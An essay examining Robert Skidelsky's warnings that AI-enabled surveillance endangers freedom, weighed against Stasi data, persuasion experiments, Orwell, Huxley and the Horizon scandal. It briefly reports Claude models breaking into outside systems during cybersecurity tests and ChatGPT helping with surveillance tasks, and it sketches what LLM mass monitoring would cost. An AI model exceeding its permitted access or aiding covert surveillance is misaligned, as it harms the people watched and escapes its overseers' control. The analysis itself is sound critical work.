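# Robert Skidelsky's warning that AI-enabled surveillance threatens human freedom

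## Who Skidelsky was and how freedom fits into The Machine Age

Robert Skidelsky (1939–2026) was a British economic historian who spent his last years arguing that digital technology and artificial intelligence (AI) give governments and technology companies powers of surveillance and control that free societies may not survive. He made the argument most fully in *The Machine Age* (2023), a book about machines and the human condition that presents the threat to freedom as one of three linked warnings.

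Skidelsky came to the subject of machines late, through his work on the economist John Maynard Keynes. He was born in Harbin, Manchuria, and grew up in a Russian household. The Japanese briefly interned his family during the Second World War, and he then spent much of his childhood in Britain. He began studying Keynes while researching the politics of the Great Depression as a research fellow at Oxford, according to the Levy Institute's *In Memoriam* (2026), and his three-volume biography of Keynes (1983, 1992, 2000) made his name. He taught at the University of Warwick from 1978 to 2006 and then remained emeritus professor of political economy, according to the university's *Reflections on the life and work of Emeritus Professor Lord Skidelsky* (2026). He left the Labour Party in 1981 to help found the Social Democratic Party, and entered the House of Lords in 1991. PoliticsHome's *Never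 afraid to speak or to change his mind* (2026) called him a political nomad, and Peerage News' *The Baron Skidelsky 1939-2026* (2026) lists him as a crossbencher, a peer who belongs to no party. He died on 15 April 2026, aged 86.

*The Machine Age* came out in Britain in November 2023 and in the United States in September 2024, under the title *Mindless*. Around it Skidelsky produced a run of shorter pieces that deal wholly or partly with surveillance and control:

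- *The Future of Work* (March 2022), a lecture in Vienna, subtitled "Is Artificial Intelligence a New Road to Serfdom?"
- *Creeping Toward Dystopia* (May 2023), an essay
- *What we should tell our grandchildren about AI* (November 2023), the lecture that launched the book
- *Age Against the Machine* (2023), an article on the book's themes
- *The Language of Political Control* (April 2024), an essay
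- *Letter in the Guardian on AI 2nd of August 2024*
- *Presentation for the Miami Book Fair* (November 2024), a talk
- *Humans and Machines* (July 2025), an essay that he assembled from recent talks

### Three stories, each with a promise and a threat

The book's stories are about work, freedom and survival. Each includes what Skidelsky called a vision of heaven and a vision of hell, and the same machines lead to both.

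The story about work, in which machines promise leisure but threaten to make people useless, starts from Keynes's 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren". Keynes predicted that in roughly a hundred years people would need to work only about three hours a day. He was roughly right about income. Average real income per head in rich countries has risen about fivefold since 1930, from $5,000 to $25,000 in 1990 dollars. But the full-time working week has fallen only from about 50 hours to 40. Skidelsky attributed the gap to three things Keynes overlooked. People's wants grow along with their means, partly because of advertising. Work gives many people a purpose, so losing it can hurt them even if they have enough money. And no mechanism automatically spreads the gains from machines to everyone.

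In the story about survival, technology could bring health, long life and protection from natural disasters, but nuclear weapons, global warming and engineered pandemics could kill people on a scale that only nature could before. In the Miami talk, Skidelsky added the danger that the computer networks people depend on could stop working.

Skidelsky begins his account of freedom with printing. He told the Miami audience that every fall in the cost of obtaining information adds to human freedom, and that this "was and remains the promise". He didn't dispute this promise, but he complained that information technology has also given governments and big business more power to limit freedom, because the devices that bring people information also collect information about them. In the preface he called the end point "algorithmic dictatorship".

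### What Keynes missed

Skidelsky starts *The Machine Age* with Keynes, though Keynes hardly wrote about surveillance, because Keynes had assumed a simple relation between machines and freedom. Keynes thought that machines would reduce the work people must do and leave the remaining time to them, so freedom would grow automatically. Skidelsky thought Keynes "curiously blind" to the possibility that the machines that free people from work might restrict them in the rest of their lives.

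Keynes knew how dictators were using surveillance in Nazi Germany and Soviet Russia. According to Skidelsky, he trusted free societies to have enough safeguards against anything similar, so he overlooked the chance that surveillance might grow unnoticed, and even unintentionally, until nobody could reverse it. Skidelsky called this the "Orwellian creep" story in the launch lecture.

This is a somewhat unfair criticism of the 1930 essay. Hitler was not yet in power when Keynes wrote it, and Keynes died in 1946, well before anyone had a networked computer at home. It works better as a statement of Skidelsky's own premise that safeguards designed against a seizure of power may fail against a slow accumulation of it. Courts and voters react to abuses they can see. In *Can We Avoid a Franken-Future with AI?*, a 2024 interview with the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Skidelsky gave another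 reason: free societies' commitment to free thought and accountable government had rested partly on the impossibility of controlling people. If that's right, the safeguards Keynes trusted never had to work alone, because rulers lacked the means to do much worse. The conjecture is plausible, but Skidelsky offered no historical case in which the law stayed the same and better technology alone broke the safeguard.

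### From engineering factories to engineering society

Skidelsky saw a mechanical philosophy behind the devices, the view that people and societies are machines, which scientific rules can explain and improve. He took the name from the Scottish writer Thomas Carlyle, who in 1829 announced an "age of machinery" and listed its elements as a mechanical philosophy, new industrial techniques, the division of labour and impersonal bureaucracy. In Skidelsky's account, the reasoning starts with nature as a machine (in the older image, a clock that God had wound up). Human beings then count as machines too, for producing value. Scientific method should therefore yield laws of human behaviour, as it yielded laws of physics, and people who know those laws can use them to build a better society.

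The last step matters for freedom because a society, unlike a factory, has no agreed purpose. A factory owner can decide what the factory is for, and an engineer can then rearrange the work to serve that purpose better. Skidelsky illustrated the problem with a question from Rick Fernandez, Google's head of learning and development, who had asked how we can optimise our lives as we optimise our technology. Skidelsky thought this confused process with purpose, because what is best for the state, or for a criminal, may be far from best for society. Talk of optimising hides the fact that someone has to choose the goal.

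Skidelsky drew on two earlier thinkers. The economist Friedrich Hayek had warned in *The Road to Serfdom* against uncritically applying the "habits of thought of the natural scientist and the engineer" to society. Hayek was criticising central planners, but in the launch lecture Skidelsky applied the warning to his fellow economists, who had sought social perfection in an ideal equilibrium of market prices. He took the idea of rationalisation from the sociologist Max Weber, who used it to describe how people come to act less from custom or feeling and more by fitting means to ends. Weber thought this process ended in an "iron cage". Skidelsky claimed that the ambition to make society as efficient as a factory or an office had turned Keynes's realm of freedom into Weber's cage, and that "digital bureaucrats" now reach further into daily life than clerks with paper files could.

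In the introduction, Skidelsky defined technology as the application of the mechanical philosophy, first to organising work and then to organising life. This is a problem because it makes technology lead to social control more or less by definition. The glossary a few pages later gives the ordinary meaning, the application of natural science to objects. Under that meaning, the link to control is a historical claim that needs evidence.

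The mechanical philosophy explains why Skidelsky refused to treat surveillance as merely a tool of tyrants. Rulers have always wanted obedience, and he granted that this needs no special theory. But he argued that the aim of control changed in the eighteenth century. Older systems took bad behaviour for granted and tried to contain it, while reformers who believed in progress wanted to build societies in which it could not arise. Reformers who hope to perfect people have reason to watch everybody, not just the suspects a ruler who fears plots has to watch. Skidelsky's chief example was Soviet communism, and he thought information technology had made control on this scale feasible.

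In the launch lecture, Skidelsky used the history of surveillance to challenge the familiar argument that privacy must give way to security in a dangerous world. Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a prison whose inmates never know when the governor is watching, dates from 1786, before military intelligence took up the idea. Skidelsky described it as part of a quest for the "perfect society" that goes back to Plato.

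The dates show that people can want total surveillance for reasons other than security, but not that security is now a pretext. Skidelsky's later statements suggest it isn't. In the 2025 essay he traced voice and facial recognition to military and intelligence needs, and he told his INET interviewer that the purpose behind technology was often military. Profit seems enough to explain surveillance by the platforms, the large technology companies whose online services collect data on their users. The quest for perfection is more useful for explaining why well-meaning people build such systems and why others put up with them. Skidelsky imagined people obeying Big Brother, the ruler in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, because he spoke to them "in an irresistibly rational way".

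### People misusing AI, or AI escaping people

Skidelsky's warning concerns what some people do to others with machines, whereas many AI researchers worry more about systems that act against everyone's wishes, including their makers'. In *Creeping Toward Dystopia*, written soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, he argued that the "real danger" was that people would use AI "to undermine human autonomy", not that AI would become autonomous, "as many tech leaders would have us believe". Any system that does a task more efficiently than humans, however narrow the task, gives governments and corporations an opportunity to control behaviour. The surveillance argument is therefore fairly robust, because it doesn't depend on machines becoming conscious or cleverer than people.

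Skidelsky did not hold to that line consistently. A month earlier, he had opened an essay called "FrankenTech" with Mary Shelley's monster turning on its creator. In the launch lecture he located the danger in "those who turn on the switches", then added that they would sooner or later lose control of what they had made. The book is inconsistent too. The Spectator's *The balance of power between humans and machines* (2023) quotes him dismissing superintelligence, an AI that outperforms people at everything, because "Science tells us that we cannot create such a being." Yet Mark O'Connell (2023), in *The techno-optimist fallacy*, quotes a passage in which Skidelsky faulted Silicon Valley's utopians for not proposing to shut AI down before it reaches that point, a precaution that seems unnecessary if superintelligence is impossible.

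By the time of the INET interview, Skidelsky was taking seriously the idea of "rogue technology", which he described as technology that takes control of our future and that we can no longer control. Asked for the biggest threat from AI, he said that it might make humans redundant and extinct. Events have since moved in this direction. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the AI company Anthropic acknowledged that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

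So the May 2023 essay was wrong to play down machine autonomy, at least in terms of what AI systems can do. This only slightly weakens the surveillance argument, since a government can misuse a system whether or not the system also misbehaves. In the same interview, Skidelsky also warned about systems that nobody understands well enough to hold anyone accountable for them. His example was Britain's Horizon scandal, in which courts wrongly convicted postmasters on the evidence of faulty software, and people with an interest in hiding the fault, including the manufacturers, tried to suppress it. This danger differs from both government misuse and machine autonomy, because no one set out to control the postmasters and the software had no aims of its own.

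### How reviewers judged the book

Skidelsky anticipated the most common criticism of the book in its preface. "The book is over-ambitious," he wrote, admitting that he had trespassed on specialised fields and only scratched the surface of their literatures. He defended this by arguing that the relationship between humans and machines had become the most urgent problem of the time, and that it called for philosophy in the old sense of thinking about the meaning of life.

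In *Human Says No*, the historian David Edgerton made the more damaging complaint that this was "not a book about machines, but about books". He said that most of the works Skidelsky discussed aren't about machines, and that Skidelsky played down the machines in those that are. Edgerton did agree that the boosters of technology need critics. Anjalika Bardalai's review for the Society of Professional Economists, also titled *The Machine Age* (2024), likewise found that many sections read like extended literature reviews. Luka Murphy's review in The Catholic Herald, *The Machine Age* (2024), criticized the book's breadth, with the economic and political history of China and India packed into one chapter. Publishers Weekly's *Mindless* called the US edition a ramble, though one with "unsettling insights".

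Reviewers mostly preferred Skidelsky when he wrote about his own fields. Bardalai thought the part on work was the strongest, The Spectator's reviewer trusted him on economics but not on science, and Kirkus Reviews' *Mindless* (2024) rated the history above the cultural criticism. Murphy, however, found the last part, on AI and the information age, the most compelling. Erik Larson, a writer on AI, was even more favorable. Mind Matters' *Erik J. Larson Reviews Sobering Recent Book on AI Shaping Society* (2025) quotes his view that the problems in the book are "civilizational, not technological", which is close to Skidelsky's own view.

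The critics made opposing complaints about Skidelsky's treatment of capitalism. O'Connell wanted a much harder attack on it. Andrei Rogobete, in *'The Machine Age' by Robert Skidelsky*, a review for the Centre for Enterprise, Markets & Ethics, objected that Skidelsky had treated technology almost entirely as an instrument of capitalist exploitation. Both readings have some basis. In the book's closing pages, which he reproduced in his summary, *The Machine Age* (2024), Skidelsky named capitalism as the chief cause of technology's self-propelling growth but denied that abolishing capitalism would make technology humane.

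O'Connell's review is the most relevant to the freedom theme because it examines how Skidelsky treated his nearest rival, Shoshana Zuboff. She coined "surveillance capitalism" for business that collects data on people's behaviour in order to predict it and sell the predictions. According to O'Connell, Skidelsky introduced her ideas through someone else's summary in the *London Review of Books*, then rejected them as too Marxist because governments are a far "more powerful and sinister agent of surveillance" than companies. That ranking needs an argument, and O'Connell found no substantial engagement with Zuboff's. Only six months before the book appeared, Skidelsky's *Creeping Toward Dystopia* had relied on her account of state and corporate surveillance as increasingly dependent on each other, without raising any such objection.

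## How being watched becomes being controlled

Skidelsky compressed his case into five short paragraphs in his *Letter in the Guardian on AI* (2024). He was replying to an article about the new Luddites who resist AI, which he thought had overlooked its "surveillance potential". He began with Orwell's telescreen and ended with the death of politics. Read together with the preface to *The Machine Age*, the letter contains an argument with six premises:

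1. Governments have always spied on their people.
2. Technology multiplies their power to spy.
3. People themselves supply the information.
4. The information allows platforms and intelligence services to predict what people will do.
5. Whoever can predict behaviour can control it.
6. Politics needs a private sphere, the part of life in which people can think and talk unwatched, and dies without one.

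The first four are mostly true. The trouble lies in the last two.

### Spying used to need people

Governments have always spied, and Skidelsky reminded INET's interviewer that there were spies in the ancient world. But in the past, rulers had a limited number of spies, so they had to decide whom to suspect and mostly left everyone else alone.

East Germany went unusually far towards removing that limit with human labour. By 1988 its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had just over 91,000 full-time employees, according to BStU, the former German agency for the Stasi's records. The Bundesarchiv's *The Unofficial Collaborators (IM) of the MfS* puts the number of informers at about 189,000 by 1989. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the population as 16 million, so the Stasi had about 5.7 employees and 11.8 informers for every thousand people, or 17,500 in total for every million.

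For comparison, suppose a government wants an AI model to read everything that a million people write in a day. Assume that each person sends 50 messages of 100 characters. At four characters per token (the unit in which AI companies charge for text), that makes 1,250 tokens per person. Add 250 tokens of instructions and 50 tokens for the model's verdict on each person. The model then reads 1.5 billion tokens and writes 50 million. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) gives prices from spring 2026 for two capable models:

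| Model | Price per million tokens (read / written) | Reading | Writing | Total for the day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5 / $25 | $7,500 | $1,250 | $8,750 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | $0.80 / $2.40 | $1,200 | $120 | $1,320 |

A small model would be cheaper still. In the experiments for *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Google's gemma-3-12b-it processed about 472 million tokens for $30.66. At that average rate, the day's reading would cost around $100. Writing a profile of each person would be more thorough but cost more. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026), GPT-5.4 wrote profiles of survey respondents for about $0.30 each. At that rate, profiles of a million people would cost $300,000.

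Human readers could not have done this. Five thousand characters take about four minutes to read, so reading that much from each of a million people would occupy some 8,300 readers for an eight-hour shift. The Stasi had only 5,700 full-time staff per million people. Technical skill is also becoming less of an obstacle. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) found that ChatGPT complied with 33 of 55 direct requests for help with tasks such as designing surveillance infrastructure, profiling individuals and writing monitoring code.

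The sum leaves out a lot, though. The government has to get hold of the messages first, and end-to-end encryption hides their contents even from the company that carries them. The model will also make mistakes. If 100 people in the million are plotting something and the model classifies 99% of people correctly, it will flag 99 plotters along with about 10,000 innocent people, and somebody has to investigate them all. Those errors might not matter to a regime that mainly wants people to be afraid. A secret police also needs people to do more than read messages, such as making arrests. The Bundesarchiv describes informers who infiltrated opposition groups and helped to break people down psychologically.

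Even so, the arithmetic helps to explain Skidelsky's remark to INET that freedom had rested partly on the impossibility of controlling people. A government can easily keep a promise not to read everyone's letters if it couldn't read them anyway. At $1,320 a day, or about 48 cents per person per year, it has a real temptation to break that promise. Speaking from a parliamentary office, Skidelsky thought Orwellian control very unlikely there, but he said that the road to it "has sort of shortened". His remark was about controlling people, though, and it needs a further argument than watching them having become cheaper.

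### What people hand over

In the preface, Skidelsky wrote that people enter the digital prison "voluntarily" but provide information about themselves "unwittingly". A person can do both by buying a phone for its convenience without knowing what it records. In his account, people enter because they are promised freedom from outside coercion, then find it harder and harder to leave.

Two of the technologies he named, voice and facial recognition, don't fit this account, because they can identify people who have agreed to nothing. A camera in a railway station records even passengers who own no phone. The third premise is therefore too narrow, and correcting it makes his conclusion slightly bleaker, because people can't stop all the data collection by being more careful.

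Skidelsky relied on Zuboff's account of surveillance capitalism, the business of predicting people's behaviour and selling the predictions, to explain commercial surveillance. In 2023 he quoted her description of an economic order that treats human experience as "free raw material". He also took from her the idea that security agencies set out to nurture and appropriate the same technologies after the attacks of 11 September 2001. This let him write in the letter as if platforms and intelligence services were a single watcher.

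Companies and states differ in what they can do with a prediction. A company mostly wants to sell something and has few ways to punish a person who doesn't buy, whereas a state can put people in prison. Skidelsky told INET that three or four platforms determine what happens in AI, but he left open whether the platforms or the state has final control.

### How Bentham's prison works

The panopticon is Skidelsky's model of control without force. Bentham's *Panopticon* describes a ring of cells around a central lodge where the inspector sits. Each cell has a large window in its outer wall and only a light iron grating on the inner side, so daylight shows the prisoner to the inspector. Lamps with reflectors do the same at night. Blinds cover the lodge's windows, and partitions inside it block any light that might reveal whether anyone is there. Walls between the cells prevent the prisoners from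 seeing one another and therefore from planning together.

A prisoner in this building knows that the inspector may be watching but can never check. Bentham thought constant inspection would be ideal but was impossible, so the next best thing was for each prisoner to believe at every instant that he was being watched. He did not think belief would be enough by itself. He expected prisoners to try small offences, move on to larger ones if nothing happened, and so learn how strict the inspection was, which means the inspector has to look often.

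Skidelsky wrote that Bentham's panopticon would in principle abolish the need for guards, but Bentham claimed only that one person could inspect more prisoners than before. Skidelsky also left out Bentham's protection against abuse. The head keeper can watch his subordinates as easily as the prisoners, and members of the public, whom Bentham called "the great open committee of the tribunal of the world", can come in and watch everybody. Digital surveillance also lets the watchers see without being seen, but the public can't come in and watch them, so in this respect it is worse than the prison.

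Skidelsky's date of 1786 is correct for when Bentham wrote the letters that make up his book, although the title page gives 1787. Steadman (2012), in *Samuel Bentham’s Panopticon*, quotes a letter of December 1786 in which Bentham told a friend that he had just finished them. They were published as a book in 1791. The idea came from Bentham's brother Samuel, who wanted to supervise a workshop on a Russian estate, and Jeremy lobbied for twenty years without getting his prison built. He proposed to hide the watchers behind curtains with tiny peepholes, which would have left their lodge almost completely dark, a problem that cameras have solved.

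### Two kinds of control

Skidelsky used the panopticon to describe the internet, but he also said that people give up their data unwittingly and that surveillance might creep up unobserved. These claims describe different mechanisms. Bentham's prisoners police themselves because they know about the inspector, whereas people who don't know they are being watched have no reason to behave differently. A hidden watcher can still steer them by using their data to choose the messages, prices or search results they see.

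Exposing a secret attempt to steer people tends to weaken it, because they can then discount what they see. Exposure is a less reliable remedy for surveillance, because it may increase self-policing by making more people aware that they should be careful.

East Germany provides some evidence on the effects of surveillance that people know about. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) asked whether places that had more Stasi informers still differed from others after reunification. The Stasi may have recruited more informers where people already distrusted the state, which would distort a simple comparison, so they compared counties on either side of the borders between administrative districts. The central government set policy, but each district's Stasi office decided how intensively to spy, so the density of informers changed sharply at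 these borders for reasons that had little to do with the people living there. They then isolated the part of each county's informer density that came from its district's general strategy.

They found that an increase of one standard deviation in the density of informers (more than a third of the average density) lowered trust in strangers by 0.1 standard deviations. People in more heavily watched places were also less interested in politics and less inclined to vote, and they earned 84 euros a month less.

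This result supports Skidelsky's view that surveillance damages public life, and the damage outlasted the Stasi. It isn't direct evidence of self-censorship, because Lichter and colleagues did not measure what people refrained from saying while the informers were listening. The result may also apply less well to surveillance by computers. Stasi informers were colleagues, neighbours and friends, and discovering that a friend has reported on you may destroy trust in a way that a company's server logs do not.

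### Predicting people is not controlling them

In the preface, dated June 2023, Skidelsky wrote that platforms and governments "can hope to control" people's habits, thoughts and tastes. By August 2024 he had dropped the hedge, writing in the letter that data enables them "to predict and thus control our behaviour".

The "thus" is a mistake. To predict what someone will do, a company needs to estimate how likely the action is, given the data. To control it, the company needs something it can do that changes this likelihood by a useful amount. In symbols, prediction requires an estimate of P(action | data), while the company's control over the person depends on a difference:

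P(action | data, company intervenes) − P(action | data, company does nothing)

The first number can be close to 1 while the difference is close to 0. A platform may be almost certain that a lifelong socialist will vote for the left because nothing it could show her is likely to change her mind. Zuboff was more careful about this than Skidelsky in the line he quoted, which lists "extraction, prediction, and sales" but not control.

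Police who predict that someone will organise a demonstration can arrest him the night before, without changing his opinions. It is therefore fairly safe to assume that a state willing to detain people can control behaviour it can predict. A company has to persuade people instead, and two experiments from 2026 measured how well AI does this.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 online conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues as a group,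 did paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points further than a chat about a non-political subject did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters. AI also outperformed professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, they gave about 21 pence more after talking to the AI and 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser.

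Anyone with access to a good model can now change minds more effectively than they could with the experts Hackenburg and colleagues recruited, at least in typed conversation. That is roughly the kind of bad news Skidelsky expected, but surveillance doesn't explain it, because an AI doesn't need personal information about listeners to produce many claims quickly. The AI's replies averaged 294 words against the debaters' 54 and were full of factual claims, which were persuasive whether or not they were accurate. When the researchers restricted the AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching.

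The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned many of the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months.

The second experiment came closer to Skidelsky's fear of a device that influences people while they use it for convenience. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and studied 3,160 registered voters from three American states who used it. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly instructed it to oppose some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whatever those views were. It was to do this only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Other participants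 kept the normal chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, this would have meant a shift of 1 percentage point from the covert argument and 21 from the open conversation. The 1-point shift was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

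The covert chatbot had some of the advantages Skidelsky attributed to platforms. Its instructions reflected each person's existing opinion, and Velez and colleagues had asked participants who already used another AI to bring over its notes on their preferences. But it had few opportunities to persuade. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics after the first five weeks to prompt more discussion of it. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard the argument more often but were no more persuaded. Participants in the covert group were also somewhat more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

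This is good evidence against "predict and thus control" for chatbots and political opinions, but it leaves other possibilities open. Velez and colleagues tested one issue for eight weeks, with deliberately restrained instructions, on adults who knew they were in a study. Skidelsky also worried about habits and tastes, which may be easier to shape than views on welfare policy. Neither experiment tested what happens when whoever runs a news feed or search engine leaves things out, which is harder to notice than an argument. Skidelsky's earlier wording, that platforms "can hope to control" people, is still defensible. As Velez and colleagues acknowledge, even an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election.

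### Politics without privacy

The loss of privacy would matter even if nobody could use surveillance to control people's behaviour. Skidelsky wrote that politics would "wither and die" unless someone found an effective way to protect privacy against the state. He argued that a public sphere depends on a private one in which people can "pause and take thought without fear of arrest or detention".

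He gave no further argument in the letter, but one is easy to supply. People often form political opinions by trying out others they later abandon, and they will probably try fewer if each one is recorded. Opponents of a government also need to find one another and agree on what to do before they are strong enough to act openly. Democracies already accept this reasoning for the secret ballot, which protects voters from employers and officials by preventing anyone from knowing how they voted.

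The phrase about arrest adds a second condition. A government that reads private messages but cannot punish opinions has damaged the private sphere without abolishing it. How much freedom remains then depends on the courts as well as the technology.

The East German state both watched its citizens and punished them. Its secret police, the Stasi, made people feel that it was everywhere and apparently all-powerful, according to a BStU collection of documents on the Stasi's fall. Yet dissent grew during the 1980s, and the Stasi failed to adequately predict the revolution of 1989 or to suppress it. *The Stasi and the East German Revolution of 1989* (2010) attributes part of the failure to ideology. Stasi officers shared the Communist Party's narrow view and gave it a distorted picture of society. Even during the revolution, they believed that presenting Party policy vigorously would end the discontent.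 In January 1990, demonstrators occupied the Stasi's headquarters in Berlin.

The later findings on trust and voting suggest that politics in East Germany had withered, but it hadn't died. This is a serious problem for the premise as Skidelsky stated it, though it doesn't quite refute it, because East Germans never completely lost their private sphere. With one informer for about every 90 people, the Stasi must have missed most conversations. A government that could read every message would leave its opponents much less room. It might not understand them any better, though, because officials who share a ruling party's illusions can write those illusions into the AI model's instructions.

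## The comparisons with Orwell, Huxley and totalitarian states

Skidelsky took his comparisons mostly from novels rather than from real police states such as East Germany. He told INET that writers of dystopian fiction, more than scientists, had recognised how hard it is to hold rulers accountable when nobody understands the systems they rule through. He drew four comparisons from three writers, and they describe quite different ways of losing freedom:

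| Comparison | What keeps people obedient | Does somebody have to watch them? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orwell's telescreen | Fear of being seen | Yes |
| Orwell's Newspeak | Having no words for dissent | Not once everybody speaks it |
| Huxley's *Brave New World* | Enjoyment | No |
| Kafka's bureaucracies | Not knowing the rules or the charge | No, though officials need records |

Only the telescreen depends on constant surveillance. Evidence that surveillance is growing therefore does little to support the other three.

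### The telescreen and Newspeak

In his Guardian letter, Skidelsky described tracking devices and voice and facial recognition as Big Brother's equipment "brought up to date". The comparison understates how many people modern technology can reach. In *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), the ruling Party watches and addresses people through two-way televisions called telescreens. It puts them in its members' homes, but most of the proles, the 85% of the population outside the Party, have none, whereas phones now reach nearly everybody. But the comparison greatly overstates what happens to dissenters in Britain or the United States, because Orwell's police torture the hero, Winston Smith, until he loves Big Brother.

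Newspeak is the Party's official language, which loses words every year so that people will eventually be unable to express a forbidden thought. In *The Language of Political Control* (2024), Skidelsky called this Orwell's greatest contribution to dystopian literature, ahead of the surveillance state. If everyone used only approved words, he argued, laws and surveillance would become redundant. (He attributed a line about making "thoughtcrime" impossible to Smith. In the novel it belongs to Syme, who works on the Newspeak dictionary.)

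The essay appeared in April 2024. In the August letter, Skidelsky called surveillance one of the most serious dangers of AI and didn't mention language. The two pieces don't strictly contradict each other, because the essay ranks Orwell's ideas and the letter ranks the dangers of a technology. They also fit together, since surveillance becomes redundant only after everyone has adopted Newspeak, and until then somebody has to listen for people who use the old words. Orwell's Party uses both surveillance and Newspeak, and Syme himself disappears, as Smith had predicted, because he speaks too plainly. The private sphere that Skidelsky wanted to protect is also where people could keep using words they dare not use in public.

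This reconciliation works for the novel but not for Skidelsky's account of the present. He thought today's version of Newspeak had come from liberal democracy, not from the state. In his account, minorities, or lobbies claiming to speak for them, press for language that won't cause distress, and governments then regulate speech to prevent disorder. He gave hate crime laws as an example. This process doesn't require telescreens, computers or a government plan.

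The argument is much older than Skidelsky's interest in AI. His 1977 essay *Language and politics* used Orwell and the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville to blame democracy for the decline of public language. But he was more forgiving then, because he thought politicians had to be vague to hold together groups that disagreed, and that society would break down without their evasions. The danger he saw was that writers would join in and allow language "to be used for police work".

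The Newspeak comparison adds little to his case against AI, partly because his examples in both essays are rather unlike Newspeak. Syme destroys words, whereas Skidelsky complained that public language was bloated, with "guidelines" in place of instructions and a "resilient, rebalanced, and regenerative" world in place of a definite aim. Padding can hide a thought, but it doesn't remove the words for expressing it. Nobody can withdraw a word from everyone at once, so people who dislike the approved vocabulary can attack it in print, as he did.

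### Servitude that people enjoy

Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) describes a society that keeps people content through drugs and psychological conditioning. In the introduction to *The Machine Age*, Skidelsky placed the novel under "spiritual extinction", one of five possible futures. He quoted a 1961 lecture in which Huxley predicted that "in the next generation or so" drugs would make people "love their servitude", producing "dictatorship without tears". As of 2026, no government rules this way.

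Skidelsky's version relies on convenience instead of drugs. He told INET that people want comfort, the technology promises it, and with "one click to approve" they have trapped themselves inside the machine. This explains why people pay for the devices that record them, which Orwell can't. It also makes the loss of freedom hard to prove, since a satisfied customer and a happy slave may give the same answers to a survey. Skidelsky would have said that satisfaction is the wrong test. He thought imperfection was part of being human, so a project to perfect people would turn them into "zombies" even if it succeeded. Readers who don't share that view of human nature have less reason to worry about people who are satisfied with the technology.

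His 2025 essay makes a more practical argument that connects Huxley's world with Orwell's. Social media free people from the authority of editors, teachers and priests, but according to Skidelsky they also spread isolation and addiction. The public then demands restrictions on access and content to protect people from those harms. On this account, pleasure creates public support for control rather than replacing it, and a government can extend its powers without frightening anybody.

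### Kafka and the Post Office

In Franz Kafka's *The Trial*, officials arrest a man and never tell him the charge. Skidelsky told INET that Kafka had foreseen a digital bureaucracy in which people don't know what the system requires, what they are accused of or whether they have broken the law. Unlike Orwell's Party, such a bureaucracy doesn't need to demand anything from its victims.

In the Project Syndicate interview *Robert Skidelsky on Keynes, AI, the future of work, and more*, Skidelsky said that digital surveillance carried risks "beyond loss of freedom and privacy" and cited the Horizon scandal at Britain's Post Office as proof.

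The people who ran local post offices had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. Faults in the software made money appear to be missing. The Post Office treated the shortfalls as theft or false accounting and prosecuted. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, which the defendants couldn't easily get. Skidelsky told Project Syndicate that the Post Office had wrongly accused hundreds of people, and told INET that courts had wrongly convicted thousands. The usual count of convictions is a little over 900.

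Horizon kept the kind of accounts any large business has to keep. It recorded transactions, not what postmasters said or thought, so none of this was spying. Prompt disclosure of the faults might have saved most of the postmasters, but more privacy would not have saved any. The case does resemble the panopticon in what Skidelsky called "asymmetric information", because the Post Office could inspect every branch's accounts but postmasters couldn't inspect Horizon.

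The Post Office scandal supports Skidelsky's point about accountability much better than his point about surveillance. But he said "no one really knew" about the fault, when some people at Fujitsu did know about bugs. The postmasters suffered more because people who understood parts of the system kept quiet than because nobody could understand it. AI models could make this worse, since their makers often can't explain a particular output even when they want to.

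### Orwellian creep

In his 2022 *House of Lords Speech on the Public Order Bill*, Skidelsky opposed a government plan for new powers over protest and compared Britain with real dictatorships. He said that governments were claiming powers of surveillance and control that resembled those of Russia and China "in their structure though not yet in the scale of their implementation". He quoted Orwell, who doubted in 1939 that ordinary people in England would defend their liberties before they felt unmistakably menaced. Skidelsky added that one menacing experience had woken him up, but he didn't describe it.

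He called what was happening "Orwellian creep", and the speech makes the process fairly clear. Parliament creates an exceptional power to deal with a grave threat such as terrorism, then later extends that power to a much milder nuisance by putting it into the same legal framework. British public order Acts, starting in 1936, had aimed to prevent street violence, and police searched people for knives, guns or explosives. The bill extended such searches to equipment for disruptive but peaceful protests. Because each new power has a precedent, this can happen without anyone planning a dictatorship.

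Skidelsky focused on two clauses. Clause 11 allowed the police to choose an area and a period in which they could search people for prohibited objects without reasonable suspicion. He pointed to a similar power in a 2019 counter-terrorism law and thought it "fantastic" to apply the same reasoning to someone who might be carrying a paintbrush.

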